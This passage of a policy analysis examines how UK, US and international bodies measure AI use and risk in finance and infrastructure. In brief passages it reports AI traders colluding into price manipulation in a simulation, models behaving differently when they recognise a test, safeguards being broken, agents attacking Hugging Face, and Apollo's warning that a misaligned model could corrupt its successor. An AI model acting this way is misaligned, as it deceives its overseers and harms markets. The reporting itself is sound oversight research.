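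The concentration figures are also easy to misread, because they count how many firms name a provider, not how much they use it. In 2024 the regulators asked each firm to list its top three providers of cloud services, models and data, and calculated the share of all mentions that went to the three most common providers. Suppose 100 firms each list three model providers, but all of them send 90% of their requests to the same one and keep the other two as spares. That provider would get 100 of the 300 mentions, or 33%, although it handles 90% of the requests. To find out how many banks its failure would disrupt, a regulator would need the volume of requests and a list of the services that rely on them.

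It would also need to know whether firms could manage without their supplier. Many firms described their cloud providers as critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving them.

Firms claim to understand the systems they build much better than those they buy, and they now buy more than half of their most important ones. In 2026, 77% relied on deep technical understanding for their own systems and 24% did so for third-party ones. For highly material third-party systems, 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and the contract. In 2024 the regulators asked a broader question, and 46% of firms said they had only a partial understanding of the AI they used, while 34% claimed a complete one. Because the questions differed, the two surveys don't show whether understanding has improved.

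Controls also weaken once a system is in use. DIGIT reports that 94% of firms in the full survey had company-wide AI policies, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, periodic reviews or tests for data leaks. Regulators that rely on these firms to report failures may learn about them late.

### What firms let their agents do

The most widely quoted results are that 80% of firms have deployed AI agents and only 2% have given them broad autonomy. Since 105 firms answered these questions, 2% is about two firms, and one more would raise the figure to about 3%.

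The 2% also leaves out many firms whose agents have partial autonomy. DIGIT reports that 46% of firms had agents that act within preset rules, and 22% had agents that need a person's approval only for certain actions. An agent that follows preset rules can still do damage quickly if the rules are wrong.

No more than 9% of firms used agents, or planned to in the coming year, to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. Developers have published many payment tools for agents, but few regulated firms seem ready to use them for their own payments. Firms are more willing to let agents write to customers, which 16% already did and 34% either did or planned to do.

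The 2024 edition also reports a figure of 2% for full autonomy, but that is the share of AI uses, not of firms, so the two figures do not show that autonomy has stayed the same.

### The Financial Stability Board's indicators

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities but cannot bind them. Its *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (October 2025) proposes indicators for tracking AI. Some are direct measures of AI use or of a risk, such as the share of a bank's important services that run on a supplier's model. Others are proxies, which track something that tends to accompany AI use, such as job adverts for AI engineers. A regulator can collect these adverts without asking firms for information.

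The FSB based its advice partly on an early 2025 survey of its members, which received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. The table compares the authorities' methods with the nearest UK results.

| Subject | What authorities collect | Nearest UK result | What remains hard to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Mostly surveys of firms and public information | 86% of firms use AI | Differences between countries, which define AI differently |
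| Third-party dependence | Survey questions on bought-in AI; general data on outsourcing | Three model providers have 54% of reported relationships | How critical each AI service is |
| Correlated behaviour | Occasional questions about herding; conversations with market contacts | At most 9% of firms expect agents to execute trades | Whether AI makes firms trade alike |
| Cyber risk | Reports of all cyber incidents; some survey questions | 57% of firms rate the current risk of large-scale AI-related attacks as high or severe | Which incidents involved AI |

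The FSB suggests indicators of a supplier's criticality, concentration and substitutability. Criticality is what would stop if the supplier failed, concentration is how much of the sector relies on it, and substitutability is how easily its customers could switch. A regulator needs all three because concentration alone can overstate or understate the risk. If 200 banks use one model to summarise meetings, concentration is high but the service is hardly critical. If the two banks that process most of a country's payments both rely on an obscure supplier they can't replace, the risk is high even though concentration looks low.

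A bank that switches to another developer's model may still depend on the same company for infrastructure. The FSB notes that large technology groups increasingly sell both the models and the infrastructure that runs them.

The biggest gap in monitoring is correlated behaviour, or herding, among firms. Only a few authorities ask about it, and they ask firms to rank it against other risks. The replies are opinions, since a fund manager can't see what rival funds hold or which models they use. Regulators have better evidence in the transaction reports that trading firms already send them. They could search these for firms that bought and sold the same assets within the same few minutes, but the reports alone would not show whether the firms had followed the same supplier's model or read the same news.

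The FSB accepts that matching indicators to particular risks is still difficult, but its proposals cover much more than the number of firms that use AI.

### How one firm's trouble could reach the others

Suppose 30 funds use the same model to judge company news. A misleading report appears, the model rates it as very bad for a bank, and all 30 funds sell the bank's shares within minutes. The price drop pushes other investors, including those that don't use AI, past their loss limits, so they sell too. Each fund's decision may have been reasonable given what it knew.

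The evidence for this mechanism comes mostly from simulation. 凤凰网财经's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, describes a Wharton School study in which AI programs traded with one another. Without communicating, they reacted to each other's moves until their trading amounted to price manipulation. Real markets have rules against manipulation and more participants, so the study shows that the behaviour is possible but not how often it would occur. Simpler automated trading did contribute to the flash crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour.

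The same article reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself. This protects them against an agent that misbehaves, but much less against herding. If 30 traders each approve the same model's recommendation, the market still receives the same 30 orders, perhaps a few minutes later. Firms also used AI in trading before agents arrived. Solicitors Journal's *Governing AI across the financial services sector* cites the 2024 survey, in which 11% of firms used AI for algorithmic trading, though much of the AI it covered was older machine learning.

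Shared suppliers have already failed, although the known example involved ordinary software. In the global IT outage of July 2024, a faulty update from one security company disabled computers in many industries at once, including banking. A faulty update from an AI supplier could be harder to notice, because a model that gives worse answers keeps running. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of the AI Consortium, a group of firms and experts that advises the UK regulators, said in February that suppliers often change their products at short notice and that firms have little control over this. They treated such updates as a potential source of correlated risk but did not report an actual case.

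Some members added that failures could be correlated even between firms that use different models. Two banks might, for instance, connect their agents to the same vulnerable software. By June, according to the Bank of England, a separate group in the Consortium was studying how automation and shared technology could make problems spread faster between firms.

Customers' AI agents could also move deposits at the same time. Many people leave savings in an account with a poor interest rate because moving them takes effort. Suppose 300,000 customers of a bank have £15,000 each, or £4.5 billion in total, and a rival offers a better rate. If they all move their money by hand, evenly over 90 days, the bank loses £50 million a day and has time to raise its own rate or borrow. If their agents all act on the first day, it has to find the whole £4.5 billion at once. A bank with £2 billion in ready cash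 would survive the gradual withdrawals but need emergency help if they all came on the first day, even though its customers had no doubts about its safety.

Mass withdrawals by AI agents have not been seen, but fast withdrawals by people have brought down a bank. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. They were frightened and had heard the same warnings from one another. Agents would need only the same instruction and the same public interest rates to move money at the same time.

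### Parliament's criticism and the Bank's reply

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded that the government, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority were "not doing enough" about the risks of AI in finance. *The UK Treasury Committee Disagrees With Regulators' Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (Deschamps Marquis, 2026) reports that the committee criticised a "wait-and-see" approach that left consumers exposed to opaque decisions and fraud, and the financial system to cyber attacks and market instability. The committee also called for stress tests based on an AI-driven market shock.

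Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, wrote to the committee on 1 April that the Bank did not accept this description of its work (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). On the same day, the Bank said that firms had yet to adopt the more advanced forms of AI but that adoption could speed up a great deal (Gerace, 2026, *Risks from AI adoption in UK financial sector are likely to increase*). The Bank had also made AI a priority for its supervisors in 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services* (2026).

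The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) shows that the regulators were collecting evidence through the survey, the Consortium, an industry taskforce and the Bank's contacts in the markets. But the committee's complaint was about managing the risks, and collecting more evidence does not by itself make banks safer.

The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA now expects firms to stress-test their own AI systems and keep fallback options. Such a test can show a firm whether its service would survive a model failure, but not what would happen to prices if 30 other firms lost the same model, or followed the same bad advice, on the same afternoon. Exploring that would require a stress test that covers many firms together, and regulators would first have to know which firms share which models.

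### What the Financial Policy Committee concluded

The Bank's Financial Policy Committee looks for risks to the financial system as a whole. Over the year, it began to consider the behaviour of AI models themselves as well as the effects of AI on markets and security.

In July the Bank's financial stability report warned that rapid advances in AI had raised risks through cyber attacks and "more stretched" share prices, according to AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks* (2026). The share price risk has little to do with banks' use of AI, since a fall in the value of AI companies would hurt even investors that use no AI.

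In the autumn the committee called ensuring that increasingly autonomous models behave as intended a central challenge, especially when they can initiate actions without a person. It also asked for clarity about who is liable for fraud and mistakes (Head Topics' *Bank of England warnt vor Risiken autonomer KI in der Finanzstabilität*). Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the committee, argued in November that delegating to an agent whose aims may differ from one's own is an old problem in finance. Legal 500 reports that he wanted firms to apply existing rules to AI agents and did not ask for new ones.

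### Bringing suppliers under supervision

A bank may be too small a customer to make a cloud company answer its questions. The UK's critical third parties regime deals with this by letting the Treasury designate suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. Financial regulators can then oversee the services these suppliers provide to the financial sector.

techUK's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* says that the designations of Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google Cloud and Oracle came on 10 July 2026, and that they were the first to bring companies from outside finance under these regulators. techUK represents technology companies, so it has an interest in how far the regime extends. The four probably include the three providers that account for 79% of the cloud relationships in the survey.

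None of the four companies mainly develops AI models. Microsoft and Google do sell access to models, so the regulators may learn something about AI through them. But a bank that buys directly from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic uses a supplier outside the regime. The government's July plan recommends assessing "critical AI and cloud providers" for designation. techUK thinks this could eventually include frontier model developers, although the plan does not say so directly.

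The plan also proposes a voluntary scheme in which a qualified assessor would examine an AI supplier once, against an agreed standard, and any bank could rely on the result. Banks would save money, and small ones would get a better examination than they could afford alone. But the scheme would add another shared dependence, so an error by one assessor could mislead hundreds of the supplier's customers.

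### Models with strong cyber capabilities

Cyber attacks are the AI risk that worries firms most. In the 2026 survey, 57% rated the current risk of attackers exploiting AI-related threats at scale as high or severe, and 80% expected it to be high or severe within one to three years. These figures measure perceptions, not how many attacks have used AI.

On 2 September the FCA published a review of how firms were using and preparing for frontier models with cyber capabilities, and the Bank published an article on using such models for defence. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience* (2026) reports that neither publication introduced new rules. Firms told the regulators that results depended less on the model than on its "harness", the tools, data, controls and working environment around it. For example, a bank can use a harness to let a model search its code for weaknesses while keeping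 it away from customer records. Regulators who survey banks only about which model they use would therefore miss much of what determines the benefit and the risk.

In October, the FCA confirmed that its existing rules on reporting major incidents would extend to significant AI failures and near misses. The government was still considering near-miss reports for other essential services at the time, so finance may become the first UK sector to produce them regularly. The number of reports will depend on what firms consider significant, and on whether the half of firms that lack ongoing monitoring notice the failures.

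### What other sectors lack

A firm needs permission to take deposits or sell insurance in the UK, so the regulators have a list of every firm that does. Energy and water companies also need licences, but a retail chain that screens job applicants with AI does not, and no regulator has a list of all the employers that screen applicants this way.

Financial firms also routinely send data to their regulators, so regulators can add questions about AI to forms that banks already complete. Named senior managers are personally accountable for their firm's AI systems, which gives them a reason to find out what their staff have installed. Most employers outside finance have neither routine reporting nor this kind of personal accountability.

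The Financial Policy Committee is the feature of financial oversight that other sectors are most likely to lack. It can compare banks, insurers and markets and assess what would happen if they all failed together. In other sectors, a regulator may know a lot about each hospital or power company, but nobody may be responsible for judging how one faulty model would affect all of them.

The regulators have so far made limited use of these advantages for AI. Their main survey was voluntary and runs every two years, which is slow for this technology. The 2024 edition appeared in the same month as the Model Context Protocol, the standard for connecting agents to tools, and by the time the next edition with comparable detail came out, most of the firms that replied had already deployed agents. Other channels fill some of the gap. Applications to the FCA's AI Lab, where firms can test products, rose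 by about half in a year and included pilots of payments by agents. In November, the FCA also opened an online collection of AI uses from more than 200 organisations, described in its *FCA launches world-first platform giving firms new insight into AI innovation*. Firms apply to appear in the collection, so it is a better source of successful examples than of failures.

The larger gap is outside the licensed firms. The Paypers reports that 80% of investors aged 18 to 40 with little experience have turned to AI for help. A general chatbot's answers currently fall outside financial regulation if they do not include individual recommendations. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told the Treasury Committee in October that this boundary might eventually have to move, but that the decision belonged to Parliament and society. He did not ask for new powers. A bank can therefore truthfully report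 that none of its own agents moves money while technology companies are preparing agents to move money for the bank's customers.

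## What published government assessments say and what followed

Few published government assessments of AI state the likelihood of a harm, its severity and the assessors' confidence. The table compares AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the assessments that US agencies wrote for critical infrastructure sectors in January 2024, and the National Cyber Security Centre's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* of May 2025. Outsiders know the US assessments mainly through a Government Accountability Office audit, *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance* (2024).

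| | AISI | US agencies | National Cyber Security Centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence on real use | Surveys, forum posts, published agent tools | Lists of uses, drawn partly from literature and talks with industry | Classified intelligence, industry knowledge, published research |
| Likelihood of harm | Not stated | Stated in one of 17 assessments | Stated in words, on a fixed scale |
| Severity | Not stated | Level of impact stated in most | Described, but not on a scale |
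| Confidence | Error bars on test results; a list of limitations | Not among the audit's criteria | No separate rating |
| Main recipients | The public, government and industry | Department of Homeland Security | Policymakers and organisations of all sizes |
| What followed | General purposes announced, but no specific decision | Safety guidelines for operators | Readers referred to existing security guidance |

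### What AISI's tests measured

Most of the Trends Report is about what models can do. AISI had tested more than 30 systems since November 2023, and by late 2025 the best models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024.

In one of the tests that involved people, participants without a scientific background tried to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those who used a frontier model as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the AI group would have. The result is good evidence that models help with this task, but it doesn't show how many people outside the study are attempting it.

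AISI's error bars also apply only to the tests. It usually ran each task ten times per model, worked out a success rate for each task, and calculated:

standard error = standard deviation of the tasks' success rates / √(number of tasks)

With 100 tasks and a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error is 4 percentage points. A short error bar means AISI knows a model's average score on tasks like these fairly precisely. The risk in real use could still be very uncertain, because what a model achieves there also depends on costs, delays and how hard it is to connect the model to other systems. AISI acknowledges this and asks readers not to treat the report as a forecast.

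The results also became outdated quickly. The report estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. By February 2026 AISI had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and two later models exceeded even that trend, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The revision raised the implied yearly growth in task length from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. AISI said it aimed to publish regular editions, but in October 2026 its website still featured the first one.

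### What AISI found about real use

AISI devoted one chapter to effects on society, with evidence on political information, emotional support and agents in finance.

AISI surveyed nearly 2,500 UK voters and found that 32% of those who used chatbots had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. AISI equates this with 13% of eligible voters, which implies that about 41% of voters used chatbots. The 13% is the better measure of exposure because the 32% excludes everyone who doesn't use chatbots.

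Two randomised trials then compared people who used a chatbot to research political issues with people who searched the internet themselves. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by almost the same amount. This is reassuring about people who look for information, but much less so about people whom someone else is trying to persuade. In separate experiments, AISI found that larger models were more persuasive, and that some techniques that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. AISI notes that other studies of misinformation have reached different conclusions.

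The evidence on emotional support comes from a survey of 2,028 people chosen to match the UK census. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction, and 4% did so daily. The report's summary gives the first figure as "over a third", which slightly overstates the result, although the true share could be that high given the margin of error of about 2 points. The daily figure probably matters more for risk. It is based on about 80 respondents, and its margin of error gives a range of roughly 3.1% to 4.9%, or between 1.7 and 2.7 million of some 55 million UK adults.

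AISI studied what happens when such people lose access by looking at a Reddit forum of about 2.5 million members for users of the companion service Character.AI. Members normally wrote about 33 posts an hour, but during one outage they wrote roughly 1,000. Many posts described anxiety, low mood or disrupted sleep. The timing is strong evidence that the outage caused the surge, but weaker evidence of dependence, because users of any popular service complain when it fails, and AISI reports no comparison with, say, an outage of an online game. Even 1,000 posts in an hour would come from at most 0.04% of members.

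AISI classified more than 1,000 servers that give agents financial tools, in an early version of the analysis that Stein later extended to all kinds of tool. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new servers let agents carry out transactions as well as read data. AISI calls this "usage data" and concludes in the report's summary that people increasingly entrust agents with transferring assets. The data alone can't support that conclusion, because they show what developers published, and AISI did not check whether the servers worked as described.

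The chapter leaves out two of the four priorities that AISI gave its Societal Resilience Team five months earlier. It has no figures on fraud, and its part on critical infrastructure covers only finance, not energy grids or telecommunications. AISI also did not combine its figures on use into an estimate of harm. To do that for companion services, it would need to know how many daily users suffer lasting harm, and how many of those would have been just as unwell without AI.

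### How the UK government used AISI's findings

Before the Trends Report, AISI had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report gave everyone else a summary of them. A factsheet issued with it, the UK government's *AI Security Institute* (2025), says the government will use the report to inform policy and guide its work with developers. The factsheet adds that findings from AISI's evaluations already feed into daily contact with companies, national security bodies and other countries. These uses are plausible, but nobody could later check whether they happened because the factsheet names no decision, department or date.

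AISI's evaluation of one model, published in April 2026, had a much more visible effect. The model was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong cyber capabilities. On 15 April, two ministers warned business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that AI models were becoming able to find weaknesses that once took rare expertise to find. Six days later, Ofcom, which regulates telecommunications, wrote to operators of essential services. Its letter, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026), cited AISI's finding that Mythos was better at exploiting vulnerabilities than any model AISI had assessed before.

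An outsider can therefore trace this finding, which came from a capability test, from AISI to a regulator and then to the operators, but not to anything the operators changed. The results of the survey of emotional support and the count of financial tools can't be traced in a similar way. One reason may be that a new model arrives on a particular day and needs an immediate response, whereas a survey result of 4% gives no obvious moment to act. ITPro reported that the October plans for incident reporting also followed specific events, a series of attacks by AI agents.

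AISI can also raise its concerns directly with the prime minister, Andy Burnham. It wrote to him on 29 November 2026, and his office published the letter the next day.

### Seventeen assessments without a level of risk

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required US agencies to assess the risks of AI in the critical infrastructure they oversee. Nine agencies had 90 days to cover 16 sectors, such as energy, water and health, plus elections as a subsector. They submitted all 17 assessments to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) by January 2024.

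The Government Accountability Office then checked each assessment for six activities that it considers the foundation of a sound one:

| Activity | Fully done in | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the method | 15 of 17 | Some sources and limits |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 of 17 | Nothing |
| Identify potential risks | 0 of 17 | Likelihood, in all but one |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 of 17 | A measure of both likelihood and impact |
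| Identify safeguards | 16 of 17 | Any safeguards, in one |
| Match safeguards to risks | 0 of 17 | Ten did not attempt it; seven did so partly |

According to DHS, agencies identified more than 150 beneficial uses of AI and reported that their sectors had mostly adopted it for work that was already partly automated. But a list of uses doesn't show how exposed a sector is, because each use appears once, whether it is in place at one power station or 400.

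Agencies also cannot set priorities without estimating likelihood. Suppose one AI fault costs $1 million and happens five times a year, while another costs $20 million and happens once in 50 years. An agency that knew only the impact would deal with the second fault first, even though its expected yearly loss is $400,000, compared with $5 million for the first. The auditors also said that agencies had not matched safeguards to risks, partly because they had not yet worked out how large the risks were.

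Much of the fault lay with the DHS template that most agencies followed, which left out likelihood, level of risk and how safeguards matched risks. Agencies also complained about the 90-day deadline and the lack of data on how their sectors used AI. A better template would have fixed the omissions but not the lack of data, without which agencies can only guess at probabilities. DHS issued a new template in August 2024 that filled most of the gaps but still left out likelihood.

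The assessments had one traceable result. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency within DHS, compared them across sectors, and DHS drew on this comparison for the voluntary safety guidelines it issued to infrastructure operators in April 2024.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, shortly before agencies were due to submit a second set of assessments. This ended their duty to report on AI every year. A 2021 law still requires the agencies to assess risks to their sectors, which can include risks from AI, but it does not require them to assess AI separately.

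The auditors' recommendation that DHS complete its guidance also remained in effect after the order ended. DHS had agreed to it and expected to finish by 31 March 2025. The recommendation was still open in February 2026, when the Government Accountability Office's recommendation tracker listed a new estimated completion date of 31 March 2027. DHS said it had paused work under a related presidential memorandum while the administration reviewed its infrastructure policy. More than two years after the audit began, the government has not fixed a gap that everyone involved acknowledges.

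### A threat assessment based partly on intelligence

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the UK intelligence agency GCHQ, has evidence about how criminals and hostile states use AI that no survey could provide. In May 2025, it judged that attackers were "almost certainly" already using AI to research victims, find vulnerabilities, write basic malware and sort through stolen data.

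It also stated likelihoods in the terms of the Probability Yardstick:

- AI will almost certainly (95% or more) make cyber attacks more frequent and intense.
- If defences do not keep up, there is a realistic possibility (40% to just under 50%) that critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027.
- Attackers are unlikely (25–35%) to develop fully automated advanced attacks, from start to finish, by 2027.
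- There is only a remote chance (up to 5%) that everyone will have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027.

This is clearer than anything in the Trends Report or most of the US assessments. But "almost certainly" appears in five of the six key judgements, and several of these are hard to dispute, such as the judgement that poor security gives attackers more opportunities. The NCSC also doesn't quantify severity, so a company reading that attacks will become more intense can't tell whether to expect 10% more damage or ten times as much.

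Readers cannot examine the intelligence behind these judgements, but they can compare the judgements with what happened later. Forecasters often do this with the Brier score, where a lower score is better:

score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Taking "unlikely" as 30%, the judgement on automated attacks would score 0.49 if such an attack happened and 0.09 if it didn't. If events rated at 30% happen 30% of the time, the average score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, which is better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. A single automated attack would therefore not show that the NCSC was wrong, and finding out would take many such judgements.

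Scoring the NCSC's judgement would also require clear definitions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without a human attacker directing them, but this happened during a company test, and the NCSC was writing about criminals and states. Its assessment also does not define an "advanced" attack, so two fair-minded readers could score the judgement differently.

### The International AI Safety Report

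The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, reviews research from around the world instead of collecting its own data. Computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired a group of more than 100 experts. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, but the UK government commissioned the report and AISI houses its secretariat, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

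The International AI Safety Report has better data on how many people use AI than on how many it harms. It estimates that at least 700 million people use leading systems each week, and says that criminals actively use AI in cyber attacks and that incidents involving deepfakes are increasing. It cites a study which found that 19 of 20 popular "nudify" apps specialise in simulating the undressing of women, but the study counted apps and doesn't show how many women were victims. The report describes such harms as well documented, but says systematic data on their frequency and severity is limited.

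Tests before release can't make up for this shortage, because models that recognise a test may behave differently in real use.

### The yearly reports due in California and New York

From 2027, state law will produce regular public assessments in the US that do not depend on a president's order. California's SB 53 gives three state bodies a yearly task:

- The Office of Emergency Services must report to the governor and legislature on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, in anonymised and aggregated form.
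- The attorney general must report in the same form on warnings from employees of AI companies who are protected as whistleblowers.
- The Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update the law's definitions, such as what counts as a frontier model.

The first reports are due at the start of January 2027. The emergency office must leave out anything that would compromise public safety, national security, trade secrets or a developer's cybersecurity. So few companies train frontier models that even a short description of an incident could identify one of them, and the office may publish little more than a count of incidents.

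A count of zero would be especially hard to interpret, because SB 53's definition of an incident could leave out break-ins like those of 2026. The law also does not require the office to estimate how likely future incidents are.

The office will know more than it publishes. Large developers must send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company, normally every three months, and California exempts these summaries from its public records law. They could be some of the most useful evidence on deployment that any government receives, because much of what went wrong in 2026 happened inside developers.

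New York's RAISE Act also provides for annual reports from a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the first report to cover a full year of incidents can't appear before 2028.

### How independent an assessor can be

AISI can test unreleased models only if developers let it. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI regained access after 17 days but can no longer take it for granted. AISI wrote in a letter that Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the US had access to its Mythos 5.1 model, according to the Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. After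 AISI regained access, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Bloomberg that a country relying on others' technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

Critics of this arrangement can argue that an assessor who needs a company's permission has a reason to be lenient. The Trends Report names no models or companies. AISI found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, which took ten minutes of expert work for one system and more than seven hours for another. A hospital choosing between those two systems could not tell from the report which was which. AISI says it wanted to show general trends, not compare developers. It has since published results for named models, including Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so companies evidently do not always require anonymity in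 return for access.

Cooperation lets AISI find faults before the public is exposed to them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities this way. They also see Britain as a possible honest broker because it is not one of the two AI superpowers and has no large developer of its own to protect. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute does not seek to impose requirements on developers. This probably makes developers more willing to share problems, but it also means that AISI does not penalise those who ignore its advice.

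Evidence about deployment is less vulnerable to this pressure than evidence from tests. AISI could survey voters, read a public forum and collect published agent tools without asking any AI company, and could have continued all three during the 17 days without new models. Only usage records would require the companies' goodwill, and a company might be least willing to share them when many hospitals rely on its model.

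A separate concern is that AISI developed inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which promoted the use of AI as well as its safety. The government's factsheet on the Trends Report lists building trust among the reasons for publishing it. A department that wants the public to trust AI has a motive to delay bad news, or to fund research on questions likely to have reassuring answers. Either would be much harder to detect than an altered figure. The roles also overlap in AISI's leadership. In September, its new vice-chair became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

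The Trends Report is evidence against the stronger forms of this suspicion, since a department intent on reassurance would be unlikely to announce that every safeguard could be broken. Being inside government also has practical advantages. AISI works closely with the NCSC and can write to the prime minister, and a regulator acted on its Mythos evaluation within days. An outside body might speak more freely but have less effect. The Government Accountability Office criticised all 17 US assessments, yet DHS has still not completed the guidance it promised.

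Cavanaugh and Camilleri would also like AISI to help British AI testing and certification companies win business. They accept that this would need a political decision to widen its remit. It could also create a bias in the opposite direction, because companies that sell AI testing benefit when customers think AI is dangerous.

Statistics offices have long worked inside governments that would prefer good news. UK statistics offices announce the release dates of official statistics in advance, so a minister can't quietly hold back a bad figure. AISI could do the same for its Trends Report. It could also state in each edition which developers had refused it access or data, and publish its survey questions so others could repeat the work.

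## What governments cannot see, and why

Surveys, usage records, published tools and incident reports often make up for one another's weaknesses. A bank's private AI agent leaves no public trace, for example, but a regulator can ask the bank about it. Even a government that uses every method has gaps in its information about models on private hardware, use inside AI companies, and dependence on foreign companies. Models also change faster than anyone can measure their effects, and the public bodies that measure them have few staff and limited powers.

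### Open-weight models on private hardware

When people run open-weight models on their own machines, governments have a lasting blind spot for those who want to stay hidden and for private individuals whom nobody asks. If a gang of fraudsters downloads a model and runs it on its own server, no developer or outside model host sees its requests. The gang will not answer a survey, and its victims may report the fraud without knowing that AI wrote the messages. A hospital that runs the same model on its own machines is much easier to find, because its regulator can ask.

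Websites that distribute open-weight models count downloads, but download counts are a poor guide to use, as they are for agent tools. With a single download, a server that produces 2,000 tokens a second could write about 173,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each in a day, while a student may download the same model and never run it. The original model's count also leaves out copies that people share privately and altered versions that they publish under new names.

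Cloud records can reveal more, especially if the cloud company runs the model itself. If the customer only rents servers and installs the model, the company's bills show what the customer rented and for how long, but normally not which model ran. A government could use these bills to identify large users and question them, but the bills don't cover computers that people own.

Open-weight models are not far behind the best models. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind can handle tasks about a third to a half as long as the leader can.

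OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a model with strong cyber capabilities, in mid-November 2026. If open-weight models continue to trail by about four to seven months, anyone will be able to download a model with similar capabilities between about mid-March and mid-June 2027. This is a rough projection from two models in one field. OpenAI can block dangerous requests to its own model, but people who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its safeguards.

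### Agent identifiers and duties on hosts

Stein and colleagues want governments to support identifiers for AI agents. These would let a company or person know when they are dealing with an agent and which developer is accountable for it, and outside researchers could analyse the resulting records. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI work with ARIA, the UK's agency for ambitious, high-risk research, to develop a research programme on identifying, verifying and tracing agents' actions.

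Identifiers would help governments count agents run by honest people, but the gang could remove the identifier from its agent. A bank could respond by refusing payments from any agent without a valid identifier. The gang would then disguise its agent as a person using an ordinary browser, and the bank would have to ask all its customers to prove they are human. Much of the burden would fall on people who do not use agents.

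Governments could also require cloud hosts to check the identity of customers who rent large amounts of computing power, and to report total use by industry. Large cloud companies already know who pays them, so their main extra work would be sorting customers into industries. Small hosts would find it harder. If compliance cost every host £200,000 a year, that would be 0.02% of revenue for a company that earns £1 billion, but 10% for one that earns £2 million. Some customers would move to hosts abroad or buy their own machines, which would hide more use from governments.

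Stein and colleagues ask who should pay for monitoring, and warn that industry-funded monitoring can be poor if the incentives are wrong. They also point out that information about misuse could help criminals, so governments would need to control who receives it.

The most serious objection is state surveillance. An identifier that lets researchers count agents could also let a government follow one person's agent from a pharmacy to a trade union to a political party. Hosts' records could become a list of people who run models the government dislikes. The danger would be smaller if the identifier named the developer and not the user, hosts reported only totals, and officials needed a court order to learn a customer's name. A later government could still weaken these rules.

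No such duty would cover the gang's server. To monitor it, the state would have to inspect the programs that people run on their own computers. That would expose everyone to surveillance to find a few criminals, who could avoid inspection by disconnecting their machines. It makes more sense to accept this blind spot and spend the money on defences that work whichever model an attacker uses.

### Use inside AI companies

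Developers use their most capable models themselves before anyone else can, and neither customers' usage data nor published tools cover this use.

Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that a misaligned model could try to corrupt its successor, and that risk also depends on procedures, such as whether a company's monitoring covers everywhere it runs the model. Apollo had an interest in saying so because it hoped to do this kind of work inside AI companies, but the incidents of 2026 support its argument.

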